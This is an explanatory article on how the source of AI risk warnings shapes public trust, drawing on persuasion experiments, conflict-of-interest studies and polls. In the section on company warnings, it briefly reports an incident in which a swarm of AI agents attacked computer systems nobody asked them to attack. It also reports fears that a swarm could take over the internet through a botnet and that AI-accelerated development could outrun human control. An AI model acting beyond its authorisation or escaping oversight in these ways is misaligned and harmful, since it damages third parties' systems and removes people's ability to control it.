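# How the source and format of AI risk messages affect public trust

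## AI companies as sources of warnings, and how trust in a source is measured

Risk messaging means public statements about the harms a technology may cause, including both warnings and reassurances. In most industries, sellers offer the reassurances, and others, such as regulators or university scientists, give the warnings. Artificial intelligence (AI) is unusual because its sellers do much of the warning themselves. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind compete to build the most capable AI systems, and the heads of all three have signed a statement that AI carries a risk of human extinction.

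Listeners have a good reason to believe warnings from people at AI companies, who know the technology from the inside. But the companies have a conflict of interest, and a listener who notices it may give the warning less weight than the same claim from someone with nothing to gain. Psychologists have studied how people weigh expertise against self-interest since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly with other speakers and topics. Other researchers study format, specifically whether talking with people earns more trust than explaining things to them. There are still few experiments on AI messages, so much of what we can say about AI companies rests on the older work and on polls.

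### Company warnings from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and published a technical report with a section on how people might misuse the model to make bombs or mix dangerous chemicals, as the columnist Rob Walker recalled in Fast Company Middle East's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*. A much better-known warning followed on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. The 22-word statement says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories. University scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed, so the warning did not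 come only from companies. The statement contained no specific demands of its signatories. Fortune (2023) noted that Altman had criticised an earlier open letter calling for a pause in development, and that the new statement left out that call.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The reason, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), was that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their own systems first.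 It promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) of input and $125 per million of output. The announcement therefore combined a warning and a safety measure with evidence of the model's skill and details of its prices. Altman called it "fear-based marketing", Walker reported, and not long afterwards OpenAI restricted access to a security tool of its own.

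By September the companies were asking for limits on themselves and on one another. On the 12th, in a week when an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a very public warning of his own, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. And a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. He proposed three steps:

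- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

He added that he was not asking anyone to halt the training of models.

Altman agreed the same day and said that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs the rival SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported both replies and noted that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres. He also quoted the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, who read the essay as a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Amodei had expected this kind of criticism, and his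 essay mentions that the company's support for regulation gets it accused of hype and of "regulatory capture", the shaping of public rules to suit a private firm.

Two more messages came in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation and listed what Anthropic had done voluntarily. On 30 November OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may become relative to people. Under their plan, a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the common measure. They also said that OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Constantin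 (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observed that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

The warnings have become more specific over these three and a half years, so it is easier to hold the people who gave them to account. Amodei's worry about the botnet covers a period of roughly March to September 2027, although the words "could be capable" leave him some room, whereas nobody can check a general statement about extinction against next year's news. Audiences can still rarely verify the warnings when they hear them. Few people can judge whether a swarm of agents could take over the internet, so they can only judge the person giving the warning, a judgement researchers call source credibility.

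### Source credibility and its parts

Source credibility is how competent, honest and well-meaning an audience thinks a speaker is. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), by the Yale psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss, is the classic demonstration that credibility matters. They tested whether the same words persuade people more when attributed to a trusted source.

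Some days before the experiment, students filled in a questionnaire about their opinions and about how trustworthy they found various sources. Each student then read a booklet of four short articles. The topics were whether pharmacies should keep selling antihistamines without a prescription, whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine, who was to blame for a steel shortage, and whether television would close cinemas. Each article had a version for and a version against, and the same text was attributed at the end to one of two sources. The submarine article named either J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist, whom more than nine in ten students considered trustworthy, or *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, which almost none did. The students answered the opinion questions again right after reading and once more four weeks later.

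Hovland and Weiss measured net opinion change by subtracting the share of answers that moved away from an article's position from the share that moved towards it. Among the 61 students who completed every stage, the net change was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. The students learned the facts in the articles equally well in both cases, so they had absorbed what they read from distrusted sources such as *Pravda* but given it less weight. They also rated the same article as less fair when it was attributed to a distrusted source.

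The effect of the source varied widely by topic. On submarines, the trusted source moved opinion by 36 percentage points and the distrusted one did not move it. On cinemas, the distrusted source, a film gossip columnist, did slightly better than the trusted one, *Fortune* magazine. With only 61 students, the figures for single topics are rough, but they do not suggest that distrust makes a source less persuasive by the same amount on every topic.

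Four weeks later the difference had gone. Agreement with the trusted sources had dropped by 10.7 points to about 12%, and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4 points to about 14%. Psychologists call the delayed rise a sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss thought it happened because people remember a claim but stop thinking about where they got it. Herbert Kelman and Hovland tested this idea in *"Reinstatement" of the Communicator in Delayed Measurement of Opinion Change* (1953). When they reminded listeners after three weeks who had given a talk, the gap between the trusted and the distrusted speaker came back. Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín pooled decades of sleeper effect experiments in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004) and found the effect mainly under certain conditions, for instance when the message was convincing in itself and the discrediting information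 came after it.

Someone who dismisses Amodei's botnet warning because he runs an AI company may, some weeks later, hold a vague belief that AI agents could take over the internet, without connecting it to a company. But news about AI constantly repeats AI companies' names, and each mention could remind people of the source, as Kelman and Hovland did. An experiment that measures belief only once, a minute after the message, cannot show which of these happens.

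Another limit of the 1951 experiment is that Oppenheimer and *Pravda* differed in nearly every way, including their knowledge of physics, how honest American students thought they were, and whether they wished those students well. Hovland and Weiss could show that these differences together mattered, but not which ones did. For an AI company, we need to know the effect of each quality separately, because the company may well rate high on some and low on others.

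*Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* (2015), by Friederike Hendriks, Dorothe Kienhues and Rainer Bromme, presents a questionnaire that measures the parts of trust separately. The Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory has 14 pairs of opposite adjectives, and respondents rate an expert on a seven-point scale between the two words of each pair.

| Part | What the respondent judges | Adjective pairs |
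|---|---|---|
| Competence (the inventory's "expertise") | Does this person know the subject? | 6, such as competent–incompetent and experienced–inexperienced |
| Integrity | Does this person tell the truth and stick to the standards of the field? | 4, such as honest–dishonest and sincere–insincere |
| Goodwill (the inventory's "benevolence") | Does this person care about others' interests? | 4, such as responsible–irresponsible and considerate–inconsiderate |

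The three parts are based on data as well as theory. Hendriks and colleagues gave the adjectives to 237 people and used factor analysis to find which answers rose and fell together. The answers fell into these three groups, and those from a second sample of 345 people fitted the same pattern. In an experiment with 137 more people, the researchers changed the description of the source, and ratings on all three parts changed too.

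On the inventory, the chief executive of an AI company could score near the top for competence and poorly for integrity or goodwill. A single question about "trust" would average these into a middling score that describes nobody's view. Publishing more technical detail might raise a company's rating for competence but do nothing for integrity or goodwill, which may be what people doubt. However, Hendriks and colleagues wrote the adjectives for individual experts. "Well educated" suits Amodei but is an odd thing to ask about Anthropic. Answers about a company may also partly reflect opinions of its best-known representative.

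Message credibility is how far an audience thinks a particular claim is true, whoever makes it. Alyssa Appelman and Shyam Sundar proposed a short measure in *Measuring Message Credibility* (2016), in which people rate how well the words "accurate", "authentic" and "believable" describe the content. Source credibility and message credibility influence each other, as the fairness ratings at Yale showed, but an audience can believe a plausible claim from a speaker it dislikes, so measuring only the speaker's reputation doesn't show whether anyone believed the warning.

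### Four judgements that surveys mix

Even that distinction is too coarse for AI companies, because they ask the public to believe their warnings, to let them keep building the technology they warn about, and to buy their products. Trust in them involves at least four judgements.

| Judgement | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|
| Trust in the company | Is this company honest, and does it mean well? |
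| Belief in the warning | Is the danger it describes real? |
| Trust in the company to manage the danger | Should this company decide how to keep the danger under control? |
| Trust in the product | Would you rely on what its chatbot tells you? |

The media critic Dave Karpf holds a combination of these that a single trust question would miss. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied to Amodei's September essay within days. He agreed emphatically with its central complaint, that commercial incentives feed a race to the bottom and make serious harm more likely. But he noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he objected to letting the industry police itself. He advised taking Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power. So Karpf accepts much of the warning but rejects Amodei as the person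 to manage the danger. He even treats the warning as a reason to reject him, since a company that describes its own industry as a dangerous race has given outsiders a reason to take the decisions away from it.

Karpf would tell a pollster that he doesn't trust AI companies, but that wouldn't mean he thinks the warnings are exaggerated. Distrust of a company can make people believe its warning less or more. One distrustful person thinks the danger is a sales pitch, while another thinks the company is hiding how bad things are and ends up more frightened than the company intended. Both would say they distrust the company, but their opposite answers about the danger would cancel out in the average.

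Trust in the product is even less closely tied to the other kinds of trust, and using a product is poor evidence of trust in any of the four senses. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she regularly uses AI to write assignments, but also that she worries deeply about its effects on children and wants the companies regulated.

### What polls and survey experiments can show

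Stewart's remarks appeared in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a story about a poll. The note at its end is a fair example of what readers should look for. According to the note, the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel between 24 and 28 September. This means NORC recruited the panel's members at random from the whole population instead of letting people volunteer. The margin of sampling error was plus or minus 2.9 percentage points. The poll found that 64% of adults think AI is developing too fast, so the true share most likely lies between about 61% and 67%.

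The margin of error covers only random sampling error. For a simple random sample of 2,140 people, it would be about 2.1 points (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 2,140)). The published figure is larger because pollsters weight some people's answers more than others' to make the sample match the population, which makes the estimate less precise. Neither figure accounts for the effects of question wording or for respondents who had never thought about the matter before being asked. On a subject as unfamiliar as AI risk, these can easily matter more than sampling error.

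A good poll can show how common an opinion is and, if repeated, whether it is changing, but it cannot show why people hold it. Reports on AI polls often overlook this limit. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) described a *Politico* poll of September 2026 in which most respondents saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity and only about a quarter called AI leaders' warnings a marketing stunt. He concluded that the public is by and large "buying what AI leaders are saying". He may be right, but the news had also covered a resignation and a rogue-agent incident, and many respondents have seen films about killer machines. The poll results would look the same if respondents' fears came from those sources and they had ignored Altman and Amodei entirely. People can also decline to call a warning a stunt without believing it. The wording of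 questions makes polls harder still to interpret. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how many people are "concerned" about a threat to human survival, but people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely.

A survey experiment tests whether the source of a warning makes a difference by changing the source and keeping everything else the same. The researcher takes one warning, tells a random half of the respondents that it comes from an AI company and the other half that it comes from a university, and asks everyone how believable it is. Because the split is random, the two groups are alike on average in age, politics, prior fear of AI and everything else that could affect their answers. If their ratings differ by more than chance would produce, the named source caused the difference. Hovland and Weiss used the same logic with paper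 booklets.

Experiments of this kind have weaknesses that their results do not reveal. Attributing a message to a university changes several things at once, as attributing it to *Pravda* did. Readers may infer that the source has less financial interest, but also that it knows less about the newest systems. To isolate the effect of financial interest, a researcher has to keep the speaker the same and vary only what readers learn about the money. One more paragraph may also not sway participants who have already heard months of company warnings. Finally, respondents are paid to read the message, while many would have scrolled past it outside the survey.

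Researchers usually express the result as an effect size, and the commonest is Cohen's *d*, named after the statistician Jacob Cohen:

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. Suppose people rate a warning from 1 to 7, the average is 4.6 when the warning carries the university's name and 4.3 when it carries the company's, and the standard deviation is 1.5. The difference is 0.3, and *d* is 0.3 ÷ 1.5 = 0.2. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare studies that used different scales.

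Cohen suggested calling a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though he meant these labels as a last resort for fields with nothing better to go by. If the name made no difference and we picked one reader at random from each group, the one who saw the university's name would give the higher rating half the time. With a *d* of 0.2 and ratings that follow the usual bell curve, this happens about 56% of the time, and with 0.8 about 71%. So even when the effect is small, many people can still trust the company's version more. A small effect may still matter when a message reaches a whole country, provided that it lasts, though the results from the Yale students suggest it may not.

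How much weight a particular *d* deserves depends on the sample size. With 500 people in each group, an estimate of 0.2 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.32, so the effect is probably real and probably modest. With 50 in each group, the interval is about −0.2 to 0.6, which is consistent with a sizeable penalty for the company, no penalty, or even a small advantage. Reporting that such a study "found no effect of source" would go far beyond the evidence.

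The most interesting hypotheses about AI companies need even larger samples. If readers distrust a company in general, its name should lower belief in whatever it says. If they are considering its interests, its name should lower belief in a reassurance ("our model is safe") more than in a warning. Distinguishing these hypotheses requires four groups, with each group reading either a warning or a reassurance from either a company or a university. Researchers then compare the difference in belief between company and university for warnings with the same difference for reassurances. With the same total number of respondents, this comparison has twice the margin of error of a simple comparison between two sources, so detecting an effect of the same size takes four times as many people. For a *d* of 0.2 and the customary 80% chance of detecting it, the required sample rises from about 800 respondents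 to more than 3,000.

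## Commercial interest as a reason to discount a claim

Discounting a claim means giving it less weight than it would get from a disinterested source. People can do this without thinking the speaker is lying. Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) explain in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* that a conflict of interest is a risk of biased judgement, which exists whether or not it actually biases anyone's judgement. A scientist who consults for a drug company may sincerely believe in the drug and still be quicker to accept a good result than a bad one.

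A low trust rating doesn't by itself show that people are thinking about the speaker's financial interest, since they may doubt the speaker's competence or dislike business in general. Either would lower their trust in everything the speaker says. By contrast, a tobacco company's profits are a good reason to doubt its claim that cigarettes are harmless, but not its admission that they cause cancer.

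Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, put this into a formula adapted from medical statistics. They start with the probability that a reported finding is true when nobody has a stake in it:

*P* = (1 − β)π ÷ [(1 − β)π + α(1 − π)]

Suppose a reader thinks a drug is as likely to work as not, and a study has the customary 80% chance of detecting a real effect and 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. A positive result then raises her belief that the drug works from 50% to 94% (0.40 ÷ 0.425). Now suppose she thinks the sponsor's influence turns 30% of would-be negative results into positive ones. Drugs that work would then get a positive result 86% of the time and useless ones 33.5% of the time, so the same result would raise her belief to only 72%. Her belief rises less entirely because more useless drugs get positive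 results. How far to discount a claim therefore depends mainly on how often the speaker would make it if it were false.

### Doctors reading drug trials

The best-known experiment on funding is *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), by Aaron Kesselheim and his colleagues. They invented three drugs, for diabetes, angina and abnormal cholesterol, and wrote summaries of trials in which each drug worked. The trials had high, medium or low rigour. The summaries named either no funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the US medical research agency) or a large drug company with financial ties to the lead author, which made 27 versions (Petrie-Flom Center, 2012). The researchers invited 503 American internists, and a little over half took part. Each read three summaries, one at each level of rigour and each with a different funding statement.

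The surgeon David Gorski quoted the main results in Science-Based Medicine's *News flash doctors aren't all compliant pharma drones*. Naming a drug company as the funder, rather than naming no funder, reduced the odds that a doctor would consider the trial highly rigorous by 37%. It reduced the odds of confidence in the results by 29% and of willingness to prescribe the drug by 32%. If half of all doctors would otherwise have prescribed the drug, that last reduction would lower the share to about 40%. The contrast with government funding was stronger, with doctors only half as willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one.

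The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones and preferred drugs with better evidence. But they discounted company trials about equally, whether the trial was good or poor, Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012). This is a little surprising, because a large double-blind trial gives a sponsor less room to influence the result. Kesselheim and his colleagues thought doctors should judge a trial mainly by its methods, and worried that too much scepticism would keep useful drugs from patients. Gorski was less worried. He pointed out that a company can run an excellent trial and still report its results selectively, and he thought the doctors' scepticism was about right, or perhaps slightly too strong.

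The trade magazine MM&M reported that older doctors, those trained in the United States, and those who strongly agreed that industry money can bias results were especially unwilling to prescribe drugs tested in company trials. It is unclear how much the participants knew about the experiment's purpose. Gorski writes that the researchers invited them to a study of prescribing decisions, whereas NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) says the 269 participants knew that the study was about funding disclosure. If they did know, some may have answered as they thought a careful doctor should.

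Researchers hid the purpose of two European experiments from participants, and neither experiment found a clear effect. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, used summaries of 75 real company-funded trials, all with conclusions favourable to the drug. They gave each of 354 French general practitioners one summary that mentioned no funding, named the company, or named the company and listed the researchers' ties to it. Compared with summaries that mentioned no funding, confidence in the conclusion on a scale from 0 to 10 was 0.2 points higher with the company's name alone and 0.4 points lower with the name and the ties. Both differences were well within what chance could produce. But the researchers had planned the trial to detect an effect of half a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed one the size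 of Kesselheim's.

Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) estimated this effect more precisely in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*. They sent Dutch psychiatrists a summary of a trial of "vinquerine", an invented drug for psychosis. In half of the summaries, vinquerine beat an established drug, and in the other half it did no better and had important side effects. Half of each kind also disclosed that a drug company had paid for the trial and employed one of the researchers as a consultant. Among the 393 psychiatrists in the analysis, the average credibility rating was 4.64 out of 10 with the disclosure and 4.76 without it. The same psychiatrists rated their agreement that a drug company can influence study results at 8 out of 10 on average, so they knew about the problem in general but didn't apply that knowledge to the summary in front of them.

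The psychiatrists may have overlooked a funding line at the bottom of a summary. They may also have thought the trial was already too weak to mark down further, since the researchers had deliberately given it a small sample and no blinding. Another possible explanation for both European experiments is that they compared company funding with no mention of funding. A doctor who reads about a new drug without being told who paid may well assume that a company did. Kesselheim also found a smaller effect when comparing company funding with no mention of funding than when comparing it with NIH funding. To measure how much people discount a company, researchers need to compare it with a source that people believe is disinterested.

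### Companies as partners and employers

Besley and colleagues made that kind of comparison with the general public. In spring 2015 they told 526 Americans, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, about a planned study of whether low levels of trans fats in food are harmful. Four organisations could take part: the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, the government's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning nonprofit. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the 15 possible combinations of partners. They measured how fair people expected the partners to be on a seven-point scale made up of seven questions, such as whether the partners would use the best evidence, hide inconvenient findings or slant the research towards industry.

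Kellogg's presence lowered perceived fairness by 0.92 points in the first experiment. In a second experiment, 627 people read about possible health benefits of new genetically modified grains, and Kellogg's presence lowered it by 0.73. Some drop was almost inevitable, since one of the fairness questions was about slanting research towards industry. The ratings of what the researchers called legitimacy are more informative. They covered whether people would change their diet because of the results, share them, or want the government to pay attention to them. Legitimacy fell by roughly 0.7 points in the first experiment and 0.5 in the second. Nearly all of this drop went together with lower perceived fairness, which fits the idea that people gave the results less weight because they expected the process to be biased. The statistics can't prove that the perceived unfairness came first, because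 people answered both sets of questions at about the same time.

Dislike of Kellogg's itself is an unlikely explanation. Besley and colleagues chose the company because students in a pre-test viewed it more favourably than similar food companies. People also didn't seem to object to partners with strong opinions. Adding the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on scientific issues, raised perceived fairness in both experiments, by 0.41 and 0.27 points. Adding the university or the government agencies made no reliable difference to fairness. In a third experiment, 222 people explained their views in their own words. When Kellogg's was a partner, 69% called it a problem, typically because it might skew the results to protect its profits. Thirty per cent thought the other partners might keep it in check.

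Christine Critchley's *Public Opinion and Trust in Scientists* (2008) found that Australians trusted stem cell researchers at private companies less than those at public institutions. Beliefs about motives explained much of the gap. People thought that public-sector scientists cared more about others and that the public was more likely to share in the benefits of their work. In the terms of the Muenster inventory, these are mostly judgements about goodwill, not competence.

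### How large the discount is, and who applies it

These experiments used different scales, so the table gives their results as approximate values of Cohen's *d*. A positive number means the company's involvement lowered the rating.

| Experiment | Comparison | Rating | Approximate *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kesselheim and colleagues | Drug company or no funder named | Rigour, confidence, willingness to prescribe | 0.2 to 0.25 |
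| Kesselheim and colleagues | Drug company or NIH | Willingness to prescribe | 0.4 |
| Buffel du Vaure and colleagues | Company and researchers' ties, or neither mentioned | Confidence in the conclusion | 0.15 (may be zero) |
| Tijdink and colleagues | Drug company or no funder named | Credibility | 0.06 (may be zero) |
| Besley and colleagues, trans fats | With or without Kellogg's | Fairness of the research | 0.7 |
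| Besley and colleagues, modified grains | With or without Kellogg's | Fairness of the research | 0.55 |

The Dutch result is consistent with a true *d* of up to about 0.25, so it doesn't really contradict Kesselheim's. The effects in Besley's experiments are much larger, perhaps because the participants saw only the names of the partners, with no methods or findings. The researchers also excluded anyone who couldn't correctly identify the partners afterwards. People who hear about an AI company's warning on the news know who gave it and usually can't judge the evidence, so they are more like Besley's participants than like doctors reading a trial.

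In the largest recent study, Barrios and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,500 American adults and two groups of academic economists in the autumn of 2023. Each person read nine short descriptions of research findings, two from science and seven from economics, and rated how much they believed each one. They then learned of a possible conflict of interest and said how much it changed their trust. On average, trust fell by 28%. For the economics findings, it fell by 34% among the general public, 29% among ordinary economists and 25% among leading ones. For the science findings, which concerned a drug and a chemical spill, it fell by 42 to 44% in all three groups.

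Because the researchers varied the details at random, the survey also gives some idea of what people hold against a conflicted author:

- When the author of a study on a trading strategy had taken a $10,000 consulting fee from a company that used it, trust fell by 37%. A fee of $1 million, a hundred times as much, brought the fall to only 44%.
- When the author of a study on supermarket mergers had earned $400,000 as an expert witness, trust fell by 36% if a private company had paid and by 21% if the government had.
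- When a credit card company supplied the data and could review the paper before its release, trust fell by 52%, the largest drop in the survey. When the company had given up that right, trust rose by 12%, though hardly at all among the general public.

A million dollars did not worry people far more than ten thousand, as it should have if they thought researchers sold their conclusions. Barrios and colleagues think the pattern fits motivated reasoning better, meaning that people with a stake honestly talk themselves into convenient conclusions. Respondents believed the findings less even though they knew every paper had passed peer review at a respected journal. So readers can keep some faith in a researcher's honesty and skill while giving the conclusion less weight. The doctors in Kesselheim's study went further and rated the methods as weaker, although the descriptions were identical.

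Economists discounted a claim less for commercial interest when it fell within their own field. When the author of the trading study had received a $1 million fee, financial economists cut their trust by 15%, while economists who study industries and competition cut theirs by 36%. For the private expert witness in the merger case, which is in the competition economists' field, trust fell by 39% among financial economists and 23% among competition economists. They all hold doctorates in economics, so training alone can't explain the difference. Barrios and colleagues suspect that researchers find it hard to admit that their closest colleagues are biased. People who work in technology may be similarly lenient about AI companies, though the survey didn't cover them.

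The percentages need some caution because respondents chose from seven phrases, and the researchers decided that "somewhat" less trust meant a 20% fall and "seriously" less a 50% fall. When they asked the language model GPT-4 Omni to do the conversion, it assigned 50% and 75%. The preamble also told everyone that the survey was about conflicts of interest, and each person reported a change in their own trust right after reading about one, which encourages people to report a fall. However, some of the reassuring disclosures raised trust, so respondents weren't lowering it automatically.

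There is also a reason why the true discount may be larger than 28%. Someone who already suspects that many papers have hidden conflicts will trust each paper a little less from the start, and will have less trust left to lose when the conflict comes out. Barrios and colleagues correct for this with

discount = *r* ÷ [1 − λ(1 − *r*)]

where *r* is the measured fall in trust and λ is the share of papers that readers expect to be conflicted. With *r* at 0.28 and λ at 0.39, the share of potentially conflicted papers they found in the *American Economic Review*, the discount is 0.28 ÷ 0.72, or 39%. The correction matters more for AI companies than for economists. Everyone knows that OpenAI sells AI, so a reminder of its financial interest may change nobody's answer, even if people have been discounting its statements heavily all along.

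The effect looks smaller outside surveys. In *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work*, Christian Leuz and colleagues (2023) found that real medical articles with a disclosed conflict were 7 to 16.5% less likely to appear on a list of recommended research for family doctors. Citations to an author's earlier work also fell after the author disclosed a conflict in a new article. Barrios and colleagues argue that these figures understate the discount because doctors are reluctant to snub powerful colleagues. It is just as plausible that people discount a claim more when a survey points out the conflict than when they come across it at work. In the medical studies that Besley and colleagues reviewed, patients likewise said they worried about researchers' financial ties, but learning about them didn't make patients much less likely to join a trial.

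Some discount for commercial interest is clearly reasonable. Barrios and colleagues combined reviews of medical research from 1998 to 2023 and found that industry-sponsored studies were on average 1.4 times as likely as others to report a significant result in the sponsor's favour. The gap was much smaller for randomised trials than for observational studies. In a shorter article about the survey, they wanted courts and promotion committees to explicitly discount papers with conflicts of interest. We can't work out the right discount for an AI company from this evidence, because nobody has a comparable record of how often its warnings turn out to be false.

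### From industry-funded science to AI companies

It is tempting to conclude from these experiments that people believe a warning about AI less when it comes from an AI company than when it comes from a university. The argument needs several premises:

- People discount a claim when they think the speaker gains from having it believed.
- They do this for AI as well as for drugs, food and economics.
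- They do it when a company speaks for itself, and not only when it pays a scientist.
- They notice that the warning comes from a company with money at stake.
- They think the company gains from having its warning believed.

There is good evidence that people discount claims because of the speaker's interests, at least when the conflict is easy to see. The null results among European doctors do not rule out a modest effect. Barrios and colleagues found this discounting for research on drugs, chemicals, trading, mergers, executive pay, ride-sharing and digital payments, so it probably extends to AI.

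Findings about paid scientists are a less certain guide to how people judge companies. A company has a more obvious stake than a professor with a research grant, and in Besley's first experiment a study by Kellogg's alone got the lowest fairness rating of all 15 combinations. But the discount could also be smaller for a company, because people don't expect a chief executive to be neutral about his own company. They do expect independence from a professor and may feel let down to learn about the grant. AI companies also know things about their unreleased models that universities cannot, which could offset part of the discount. The drug experiments did not test this, because the company and the NIH had funded identical trials.

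Readers can probably notice the conflict of interest at first, because news reports of these warnings name the company and often mention its commercial plans. But as the students at Yale showed, people may later remember the claim and forget who made it.

The last premise, that people think the company gains from its warning, is the weakest. The drugs in Kesselheim's study and the treatments in the French experiment always worked, and Besley's participants saw no results. Most of this research therefore measures how people react when a company has reason to make its product look good. An AI company's reassurance that its model is safe does make the product look good, but its statement that the model could help someone take over the internet seems, on its face, to make it look bad.

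A few of the experiments varied whether the finding suited the interested party. Barrios and colleagues described a study, based on industry data, of whether ride-sharing had benefited a city. Trust fell by 27% when the study favoured the industry and by 13%, about half as much, when it didn't. So people took the direction of the finding into account, but that doesn't explain the whole loss. Some of the remaining loss may be general suspicion of business. It may also have nothing to do with motives, because outsiders couldn't check the industry's data whichever way the result went.

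Results for the general public alone are less consistent. When the author of a study on taxes and growth had earlier written a book favouring higher taxes, ordinary Americans cut their trust by 19% whether the study agreed with the book or contradicted it. Economists trusted her slightly more if the study contradicted her book. The public did pay attention to direction with political donors, cutting their trust by 33% when a Republican donor reported a finding that suited Republicans and by 11% when the finding suited Democrats. Perhaps people can more easily tell which conclusion helps a political party than which helps someone who has written a book about taxes. Tijdink's psychiatrists found the unfavourable result for vinquerine 0.81 points more credible than the favourable one, but the margin was the same whether or not a company had paid, so they seem to have distrusted good news about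 drugs in general.

It is harder to tell which conclusion helps an AI company than it is in these other cases. A warning might put off customers and bring on regulation. It might also help the company by advertising how powerful its product is, which was Altman's complaint about Anthropic's announcement, or by leading to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. People who think mainly of the harm to the company would see it as speaking against its own interest and have no reason to discount the warning, while those who think mainly of the publicity would discount it much as doctors discount a drug company's trial.

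Suppose a listener thinks a danger is as likely to be real as not, and that an independent laboratory would warn of it 80% of the time if it were real and 5% of the time if it weren't. By the formula at the beginning of this section, a warning from the laboratory would raise her belief to 94%. If she thinks an AI company would also warn, for publicity, in 30% of the cases where the laboratory would stay silent, the same warning from the company would raise her belief to only 72%. If she instead thinks the company suppresses half of its researchers' warnings, true and false alike, its warning rates are half the laboratory's, 40% and 2.5%, and a warning that does get out would still raise her belief to 94%.

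Her suspicion matters when the company gives no warning. Silence from the independent laboratory would lower her belief in the danger to 17%, but silence from the company would lower it only to 38%, because the company might be hiding something. Besley's participants mostly had this kind of suspicion, that a company would hide or distort bad news about its products. It is a reason to doubt an AI company's reassurances and to want somebody else to run the safety tests, but not to doubt the company's warnings. The discount in these experiments extends to warnings only for people who think AI companies invent or exaggerate dangers for commercial gain, which was a minority view in the *Politico* poll.

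## Warnings that seem to go against the speaker's interest

A warning against interest is one that the audience thinks will leave the speaker worse off. Such warnings tend to be unusually convincing because listeners can't attribute them to self-interest.

### Experiments on arguing against one's interest

Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams ran the classic experiment in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966). They gave people a newspaper interview about the courts with either Joe "The Shoulder" Napolitano, an invented career criminal, or a respected public official. The speaker argued either for stricter courts and harsher sentences or for more lenient ones.

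When Napolitano argued for leniency, which would have suited him, he persuaded nobody, and opinion moved slightly the other way. When he argued for stricter courts, he was about as persuasive as the official. *Being Human Chapter 8*, a textbook chapter from Rozenberg Quarterly, cites the study as evidence that people trust speakers more when they have nothing to gain. Alternatively, readers may have taken Napolitano for an expert on deterrence, since a criminal presumably knows what criminals fear. Similarly, warnings from people who work at AI companies may be convincing because they go against those people's interests or because insiders know the technology.

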